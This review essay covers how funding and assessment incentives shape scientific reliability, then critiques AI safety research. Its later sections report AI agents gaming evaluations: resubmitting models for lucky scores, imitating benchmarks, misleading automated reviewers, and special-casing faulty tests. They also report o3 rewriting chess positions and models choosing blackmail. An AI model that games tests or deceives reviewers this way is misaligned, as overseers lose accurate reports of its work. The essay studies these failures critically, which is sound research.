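Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens cite these figures in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019). They extended the original selection model to ask whether journals and funders could stop the decline while employers kept counting papers.

As before, one in ten hypotheses is true, and new labs copy the methods of labs that publish a lot. Each lab now starts with a false positive rate of 5%, a power of 0.8 and enough money for ten studies, after which it needs grants. In this version, careful work takes no longer than careless work, so reform looks easier than it would in the original.

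The table applies these assumptions to 100 studies by a careful lab with a 5% false positive rate and 100 by a careless lab with a 50% rate.

| What journals do | Careful lab's papers | Careless lab's papers | Share of the careless lab's papers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish only positive results | 12.5 | 53 | 85% |
| Also publish half of negative results | 56 | 77 | 60% |
| Publish everything | 100 | 100 | 47% |
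| Publish only positive results, but reviewers stop 90% of errors | 8.5 | 12.5 | 36% |

Very good reviewers would clean up the literature, but the careless lab would still publish almost 50% more papers than the careful one, so new labs would keep copying it. In the simulations, too, journal reforms usually improved the published papers much more than they improved the labs. Smaldino and colleagues worry that this progress would be fragile, because the labs could fill journals with bad work again if journals relaxed their standards.

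### Why a plain lottery is not enough

Some reformers want funders to award grants by lottery, which would save scientists time and give less weight to reputation. Smaldino and colleagues modeled ten labs applying for each grant. They compared giving the grant to the lab with the most publications, to the lab with the lowest false positive rate, and to a lab drawn at random.

Allocating funding by lottery slowed the decline but led to the same result as rewarding publications. Careful and careless labs receive the same amount of money on average, but the careless labs produce more papers with it and so have more successors.

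Giving grants to the most rigorous applicant worked well when grants were small, but large grants let a careless lab that had been lucky early on publish for a long time before it needed money again.

A lottery restricted to labs below a certain false positive rate also worked, because labs above the limit eventually ran out of money and stopped publishing. Even excluding only labs with a rate of 30% or more often cut the share of published findings that were false by 60%, compared with a plain lottery. But much of that improvement probably comes from better journals, because if labs drifted up to the limit and journals published only positive results, 77% of their published findings would still be false.

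The proposal works only if funders can recognise rigour. Smaldino and colleagues admit this is difficult, and suggest looking for signs such as preregistration, open data and a strong theoretical basis for the hypotheses. Scientists can produce some of these signs without doing better work, for example by preregistering a vague plan. The most rigorous grant proposals may also be dull, and the model doesn't cover how funders should weigh rigour against originality.

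### What funders have learned from lotteries

Most real proposals resemble the restricted lottery. *Research Funding: the Case for a Modified Lottery* (Fang and Casadevall, 2016) argued that reviewers can't reliably pick out the very best applications, so they should identify a group of strong ones and leave the final choice to chance. Funders that do this usually screen proposals for overall quality rather than for a low false positive rate.

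The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has drawn lots for its small grants since 2022. About 60% of applicants pass the quality check and enter the draw. Applications rose by about 70%, the academy reported when it extended the trial (British Academy, 2025). Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the small grants with the academy's fellowships and found that the small grants gained about 500 applicants a year. Unless the budget also grows, a 70% rise cuts each applicant's chance of a grant by about two fifths. Reviewers no longer have to rank the applications that pass, but they have more applications to check.

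The awards also became more diverse. After the change, researchers of Asian or British Asian heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applications and from 11% to 17% of awards. The gap between applications and awards stayed at two percentage points, so the awards seem to have changed mainly because the mix of applicants changed.

Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) uses a lottery only for proposals just below the top tier. Analyzing its own results, NERC (2025) found that this had a small effect on differences in success rates between groups, often too small to be statistically significant. White applicants' success rate was about 9 percentage points higher than other applicants'. A more typical draw would have left a gap of about 12 points, so part of the apparent improvement was luck. Even a lottery among all fundable proposals could have done little to close the gaps, because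 reviewers had already decided which proposals were fundable.

From 2017, Germany's Volkswagen Foundation used both a jury and a lottery in a programme for risky ideas. In each round the jury chose 15 to 20 projects, and the foundation then drew the same number from all the eligible applications. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of the projects chosen by each method led to publications. Ulrike Bischler, who supervised the programme, took this as evidence that the lottery had not lowered quality. But publication is weak evidence that a project's findings were right, and the lottery's advocates object to rewarding people for producing papers. Other researchers who study peer review told the foundation that funding by lot risks becoming arbitrary.

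Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) used a New Zealand lottery for health research funding as a randomised trial in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers, with an uncertainty range from 0.67 to 1.39, and the two groups had similar numbers of citations.

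This trial tested what the money achieved, not whether a lottery chooses better than a panel. But it is relevant to Smaldino and colleagues' model, in which labs without grants stop publishing. If unsuccessful applicants publish about as much as successful ones, perhaps because they have other funding, a funder can't stop careless labs from spreading just by turning them down. The trial was too small to establish whether unsuccessful applicants do publish about as much.

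### Longer and safer funding

Funders can also give scientists more time and penalize failure less. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that he would lose his funding if he had no strong results in time. The method worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007.

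The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, tries to make it safer for scientists to take risks. It funds people instead of projects, typically for five years at a time, whereas the standard NIH grant pays for a specified project for three to five years. Investigators seeking renewal submit only their five best papers from a period in which they publish 29 on average. Those who are not renewed receive two more years of support while they look for money elsewhere.

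Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared 73 Hughes investigators appointed from 1993 to 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mainly on ordinary grants. Dropping people who had no close counterpart in the other group left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled the investigators', and looked at how each scientist's output changed.

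| Outcome for Hughes investigators | Compared with similar prize winners |
|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the most cited 1% | 97% more |
| Papers cited less than any of the scientist's earlier work | 35% more |

The Hughes investigators had more hits and more failures, as expected if they took more risks. They also moved further from their earlier topics and worked on newer ones. The failures suggest that the committee did not simply pick rising stars, who should have failed less often. But it may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something bold. Azoulay and colleagues also note that the investigators, who had generous budgets, did not publish more papers per dollar.

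The study measured novelty and impact, but not replicability. Large studies in psychology found no link between citations and replicability, so we can't judge from the extra hits whether the work was sound. The five-paper rule removes the reward for publishing many small studies, but it could also make a single striking result count for too much, as in Higginson and Munafò's model. Long contracts may well encourage bold research without making it more reliable.

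### Assessment without journal metrics

Several campaigns want employers to judge research itself instead of relying on publication counts and journal prestige. The best known is the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which recommends that institutions consider everything a scientist's research produces and not judge individual scientists by the impact factors of the journals they publish in. In Europe, research organisations and funders drew up an Agreement on Reforming Research Assessment in 2022 with help from the European Commission, as Fessl reported in *Agreement Reached on Research Assessment Reforms*. Its signatories make ten commitments and form the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA).

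*CoARA by numbers* examines participation across 3,439 European universities and colleges, but a university can sign up without changing how its committees hire. James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute, told an OECD workshop on research assessment that discussion of the subject remains "very normative" and needs better evidence, according to the institute's account, *Rethinking research assessment at the OECD*.

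The Netherlands offers some of the best evidence on whether practice has changed. Since 2020 its universities and funders have run a joint programme, Recognition & Rewards, to give more weight to teaching, teamwork, leadership and open science. The programme surveyed academics in 2024 and January 2026. According to its summary of the second survey (Recognition & Rewards, 2026), respondents broadly supported these aims but said that publications and grants still played a decisive part in appointments and promotions. Their view of how much research counts towards promotion had changed little since 2024.

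The programme's own commentary, *Support and criticism go hand in hand* (2026), calls the results encouraging and confronting. More than 40% of respondents saw positive changes in policy, but most saw little or no change in daily work. Between 30% and 40% didn't know what criteria their institution used. Many felt they now had to excel at everything, and almost a third reported a heavier workload. But the share who felt their contribution to a team was recognised rose from 53% to 59%.

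Respondents also complained that they depended more on their managers, and one called the programme "largely a form of favouritism". The risk of favouritism is the best argument for counting papers. A count is a poor measure of quality, but candidates know what it is, and a manager can't easily adjust it to help a friend. Employers who stop counting papers need criteria that are just as clear.

The survey has serious limits. Only 14.1% of those invited responded, according to the University of Groningen's page on the results (2026), and people with strong views may have been more likely to do so. It also measured academics' beliefs about promotions rather than committees' actual decisions. A better test would compare the publication records of people hired before and after the reform, or ask committees to choose between invented candidates. An earlier survey at one Dutch university, *Recognition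 & Rewards Maastricht University. Evaluation and Recommendations*, similarly found that most staff had heard of the policy but saw its effect as neutral or unclear.

### Bonuses and government orders

In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told institutions to stop paying cash for papers and to rely less on counts of internationally indexed papers when hiring and promoting. They wanted assessors to read a few representative works instead. Banning cash bonuses was a sensible first step because they are the incentive most strongly linked to image manipulation.

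The ban did not end the trade in papers. In a survey conducted in 2022 and 2023, after the ban, almost half of the Chinese medical residents sampled admitted buying, selling or ghostwriting papers. Even without a bonus, a doctor who needs a publication for promotion still has a reason to buy one. The survey can't show whether the ban helped, because there is no comparable figure from before the ban.

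In May 2025, US President Donald Trump signed the executive order "Restoring Gold Standard Science". It directs federal agencies to favour science that is reproducible and open about error and uncertainty, and to accept negative results. Reformers have wanted these things for years. Critics object mainly to the enforcement, since the order gives political appointees a role in deciding whether agency scientists have broken the rules. An administration could use that power to reject findings it dislikes, for example by dismissing a study of a rare disaster because nobody can repeat it.

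The order sets standards for research but doesn't change how universities hire. Paying for replications comes closer to changing incentives. The NIH has begun offering to have contract laboratories repeat some of its grantees' experiments, which doesn't rely on scientists who would earn little credit for the work. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, however, even frequent replication did not stop careless labs from spreading.

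### Rewarding groups

All these reforms still judge scientists one at a time. In *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023) argue that this overlooks much of what a scientist contributes. They imagine a hiring committee choosing between Amber, who has six papers and a major grant, and Kotrina, who has two papers and a modest grant. Amber looks better until the committee learns that she exploits her students, writes poor reviews and publishes results that will waste other people's time. Kotrina works carefully and helps her colleagues, but the benefits show up mostly in other people's publication lists.

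Poultry breeders faced a similar problem. The hens that laid the most eggs were often the ones that pecked and cannibalised their neighbours, so breeding from the best layers could lower total production. When breeders instead bred from all the hens in the most productive coops, mortality fell from 68% to 9% within a few generations, and egg production rose from 91 to 237 eggs.

An example shows how group rewards could help science. Suppose that checking a colleague's code takes a scientist one unit of effort and is worth three units to the colleague. A scientist rewarded only for their own papers has no reason to do it. If four people share both the rewards and the effort equally, each gains half a unit when one of them checks another's code. But if they share only the rewards, the checker gets back three quarters of a unit for one unit of effort, and so still has no reason to do it. Group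 rewards work only if members also share the effort or can tell who is shirking.

The comparison with hens also has a weakness. Farmers selected coops by counting eggs, which were what they wanted. The aim of science is reliable knowledge, and funders who compared departments by counting papers would favour careless departments over careful ones. Moving competition from individuals to groups could make scientists kinder to their colleagues without making their findings more reliable. Funders who rewarded groups would therefore still need a better measure of good research.

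Longer contracts have the best evidence of changing research itself among the reforms to careers and funding, and that evidence concerns novelty and citations. Studies of funding lotteries have mostly measured who applies, who wins and how much they publish. The evidence on new assessment rules consists largely of signatures and opinions. Restricting lotteries to rigorous labs is supported by a simulation, while the argument for rewarding groups relies largely on theory and on experience in other fields. Funders that already choose some projects by panel and others by lottery could learn more by paying independent laboratories to repeat a sample of both kinds.

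## Claims and evaluations in AI safety research

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Many of them work for the companies that build the systems. Their findings can influence which models companies release and which laws governments pass, so exaggerating either the danger or the safety of AI could lead to harmful decisions.

### Which conditions hold

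AI safety research has several of the conditions that reward haste and exaggeration in the models described earlier. Researchers publish quickly and without review, often in blog posts or on social media. They disagree about how to measure things like deception. Replications seem to be rare, and apparently no one has estimated how many findings would replicate.

Other conditions are more favourable. In Smaldino and McElreath's selection model, careless labs spread partly because other labs check so few of their papers. Repeating an experiment on a language model is often quick and cheap, provided the model and the code are public. For example, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training then misbehaved on unrelated tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, followed up this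 finding at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and released their code and some of their trained models. (RL is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs.)

Critics also respond quickly. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a long commentary on a report about AI research at Anthropic, appeared four days after the report. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

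But when experiments are easy to run, their results can be less reliable. In the simulations by Tiokhin and colleagues, scientists ran larger studies when each study was harder to start. A researcher who can run an experiment in an afternoon can easily try 20 versions of a prompt and report the one that worked, which may have worked only by chance.

Companies also have commercial reasons to distort results, since they want customers and investors and may want to avoid restrictive laws. An exaggerated claim can bring citations to its author and sales to the author's employer, so readers can't tell the motive from the exaggeration alone. None of the studies below compares safety researchers who have more credit at stake with those who have less. For human researchers in this field, the link to credit is therefore only inferred from the models and from evidence about other sciences.

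### Claims that AI models scheme

An AI system schemes if it secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and a gorilla called Koko learned over 1,000 signs. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped to take his chimpanzee, Nim, to the African jungle as an interpreter. But when Terrace recorded and analysed every exchange, he found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim's signs. After he published this, funders withdrew from the field.

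Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar faults in research on scheming. They say researchers rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions and clear theories, and exaggerate what their results mean. In one popular anecdote, OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model.

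In another study, researchers tested whether models would cheat at chess. They counted some unexpected moves as hacking because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent. However, it might have just played badly. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the main claim about OpenAI's o3 model, which tried to rewrite the positions on the board in 74% of games.

Many experiments give a model a goal, tell it to achieve the goal at all costs, and leave it an unethical way to do so, such as blackmail. A model that chooses the unethical option may be following instructions rather than pursuing its own goals. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If the model wavers as often as in the original experiment, the original result is alarming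 mainly because of its story.

Summerfield and colleagues explain the two fields' errors differently. The ape researchers could hope for fame and perhaps a Nobel Prize, whereas most AI safety researchers sincerely worry about powerful AI, which may lead them to read too much into ambiguous behaviour. If so, this is a mild form of the problem Bright described, in which people who care about the truth mislead others. But alarming results also attract press coverage, so an ambitious researcher would be tempted to exaggerate in the same direction. Summerfield and colleagues don't test either explanation.

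Summerfield and colleagues anticipate several objections from researchers in the field. One is that these researchers are worried about future models and don't really think current ones scheme. Summerfield and colleagues answer that the papers suggest otherwise, and cite the title "Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming". This is a weak example, because they distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, and the title claims only that models can scheme.

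Another objection is that one case is enough to show that a danger is possible. A team whose model had lied about insider trading called its result an existence proof and declined to say how often such lies would occur in practice. This is a good reason to publish an anecdote, but not to cite it later as evidence that models often lie.

As with the early warnings about BPA, researchers can recommend precautions against scheming on weak evidence without presenting that evidence as strong. This holds even if, as some researchers may also argue, weak evidence should count because scheming could be catastrophic.

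Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison with apes fails in one respect, because AI models improve every few months. A study with every possible control might come out too late to matter. In Heesen's terms, the best level of reliability is lower when results go out of date quickly, but Summerfield and colleagues think the field favours speed too much.

### A null result that researchers published

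Researchers can also exaggerate how well safety tools work. Some want to read a model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers, to find out whether it is deceiving people. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each item will correspond to a concept people can understand.

Researchers have often judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct a language model's internal activations and how easily an automatic system can describe their features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, these scores were similar for autoencoders trained on a trained language model and on one with random parameters. A random model has learned no concepts, so high scores don't guarantee that an autoencoder has found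 any.

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test, in which they used autoencoders to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from those used in training. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that need little compute and are trained directly on a model's internal numbers. The team then deprioritized basic research on autoencoders.

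Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, similarly found that simpler methods could match autoencoders at tasks such as spotting poor-quality data. They add that autoencoders might still be useful for other tasks. The two studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent.

DeepMind's team posted its results informally because it didn't think they would make a good paper, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues presented theirs at a major machine learning conference. In the TESS experiments, most null results went unpublished because researchers never wrote them up. An informal post takes less work than a paper, so researchers can use one to share results they would otherwise leave unpublished.

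However, these null results may have been unusually easy to publicise, because news that a fashionable method disappoints is surprising and can earn credit. Autoencoders had been a popular subject for well over a year, but few studies had compared them rigorously with standard methods, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the second study. A null result about an obscure method might still go unpublished, and the field seems to have no list like TESS's that would let anyone count the unpublished results.

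### Benchmarks and leaderboards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score models. Researchers can gain credit from high scores, and companies can gain customers, so it matters whether benchmarks measure what people think they measure. Psychologists call this property construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the idea to benchmarks for language models. A valid test of reasoning, for example, should cover all the important kinds of reasoning. Its scores should also agree with scores from other tests of reasoning, but not with scores from tests of something else.

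*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) expresses these last two requirements mathematically. It treats an ability as not directly observable and examines what can be inferred about it from the correlations between benchmark scores.

Many safety benchmarks seem to fail the last requirement. *Safetywashing* (2024) examined dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general ability and with the computing power used in training. If the correlation were 0.9, general ability would account for 81% of the variance in safety scores. A company could then advertise a more capable model as a safer one. More capable models may be safer in some ways, for instance because they understand instructions better, but such a benchmark can't show whether safety research achieved anything.

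Some later work separates safety from general ability more carefully. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared each model with itself before and after about 30 minutes of extra training, so any improvement in safety can't have come from using a larger model. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability, since a model that gets worse at everything may also become less able to misbehave.

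Even a valid benchmark can mislead if companies choose which scores to publish. Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

This is the file drawer problem again. Suppose a company tests several equally good versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows how much the best score overstates the model's quality on average.

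| Versions tested | Average exaggeration in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 150 | 26 points |

The versions a company tests differ in quality, so picking the best one also brings some real improvement. But readers can't tell how much unless they know how many versions the company tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* documents the selective disclosure well, but the motive is probably more commercial than scientific, because a high rank helps sell a model. Chatbot Arena ranks general quality, not safety, but companies could select safety scores in the same way.

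### Companies that evaluate their own models

Companies also judge whether their own models are dangerous. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for research sped up by AI. According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

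In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public *Risk Report* (2026) that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed twofold.

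METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, read the private version. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

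Anthropic's public wording was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty. In a separate study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the main benchmark estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. A fixed threshold gives companies a reason to emphasise which side they are on, much as scientists do when a p value is near 0.05.

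The motive behind the wording, if there was one, is unclear. Admitting to dangerous acceleration could bring closer scrutiny, but rapid progress also appeals to investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to Cotra, the company wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz also credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming information in August. The episode shows how a company can make a true but unhelpful statement, but it does not show that credit incentives were the cause.

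### Who pays and selects the evaluators

Independent outside evaluators can help correct such statements. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of acceleration but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and examining internal data.

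Access may matter more than money. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) required Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could tell readers about important redactions, but readers can't check the conclusions that depend on the removed evidence.

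The terms of these reviews have varied. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review of a different part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during the company's review. They expected different terms in future. That part of the August report also contains a review by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and so not an independent evaluator.

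An evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to be lenient, but there is no evidence that METR was. It published a conclusion less reassuring than the company's own, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so its expectations probably didn't produce that conclusion. Outside review can also change what a company publishes. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version.

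The larger problem is the evidence that evaluators are never shown. Turner and colleagues could count unpublished antidepressant trials because drug companies had to register them with the FDA. There seems to be no comparable register of the tests that AI companies run on their own models. A company can therefore choose its evaluator, the questions and much of the evidence, and even an honest evaluator can't correct for those choices.

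### AI agents that do research

AI agents now do some safety research. Their designers can reward them with scores and rankings that resemble credit, even though the agents have no careers to advance.

Chen and colleagues had teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. Each agent proposed a training method, tested it and received a score. The agents could see one another's results on a shared leaderboard. The best methods reduced all ten problems, including on tests the agents had never seen. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one.

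This research is useful and cheap. Chen and colleagues say an agent cost about $4 an hour, while they paid each human researcher $150. But the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the highest of so many scores exaggerates the agents' performance, as the last row of the earlier table suggests.

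Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A scientist who repeats an analysis until the result is significant does much the same thing. In ten cases agents imitated the benchmark in their training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on a leaderboard. The reported results exclude all 39.

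Chen and colleagues used safeguards that resemble a Registered Report. Before training a model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it could not change after seeing the result. An automated reviewer checked the code and compared it with the paper, and a separate system did the scoring. The link between reward and cheating is fairly direct here, since the agents had to raise a score and some cheated to do so. But Chen and colleagues did not test agents without a leaderboard, so they can't say how much the ranking contributed to the cheating.

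The agents also crowded into popular methods, as Kitcher's chemists did. Of the proposals on flattery, 98% took the same basic approach. When two extra agents had to propose something more novel, they did at least as well on the main score, though a separate test gave mixed results. A designer can thus impose variety without competition for credit, but it isn't clear how much the variety helps.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested more directly how rules about acceptance affect agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Their instructions prohibited code that gave special answers to pass the tests, and required them to stop and explain if they couldn't finish honestly. An agent counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by using such code. Vaid preregistered 17 experiments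 with 20,111 agents in total. The table shows results from several of these experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

| What the agent knew or saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Worked alone | 7% |
| Worked alone, but was told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Saw an accepted cheat, then a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
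| Saw a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

One sentence about what gets accepted was therefore enough to make cheating much more common. Warnings from honest teammates worked better before a cheat was accepted than afterwards. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat they had seen was unmarked, and 82% cheated when it was marked as accepted.

Vaid's experiments show that acceptance affects behaviour, but the link to credit is inferred. The agents gained nothing lasting from acceptance, because they did not learn from it and had no later job or grant to win. They may have taken acceptance as permission. They also saw working code in a teammate's cheat, which would explain why many copied even rejected cheats. In networks of 256 agents where nobody's work was marked as accepted, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of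 the others.

The closest parallel is Smaldino and McElreath's argument that scientists imitate successful labs, whether or not they think about credit. The parallel would be closer if developers trained new models on accepted work, because cheating could then pass from one generation of models to the next. Vaid did not test this and calls it an open problem.

The abstract makes the problem sound more general and more alarming than the results warrant. It mentions six frontier models, but 80% of the agents ran on one of them. It leaves out that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It reports that cheating carried over to new problems, but not that all 3,055 agents in the large networks followed the rules on their second problem.

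Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Chen and colleagues used a hidden benchmark for a similar reason, and it worked well because they already knew which ten problems they wanted to fix. They warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard for people to check, and that agents that pursue high scores more strongly might learn to manipulate the evaluation.
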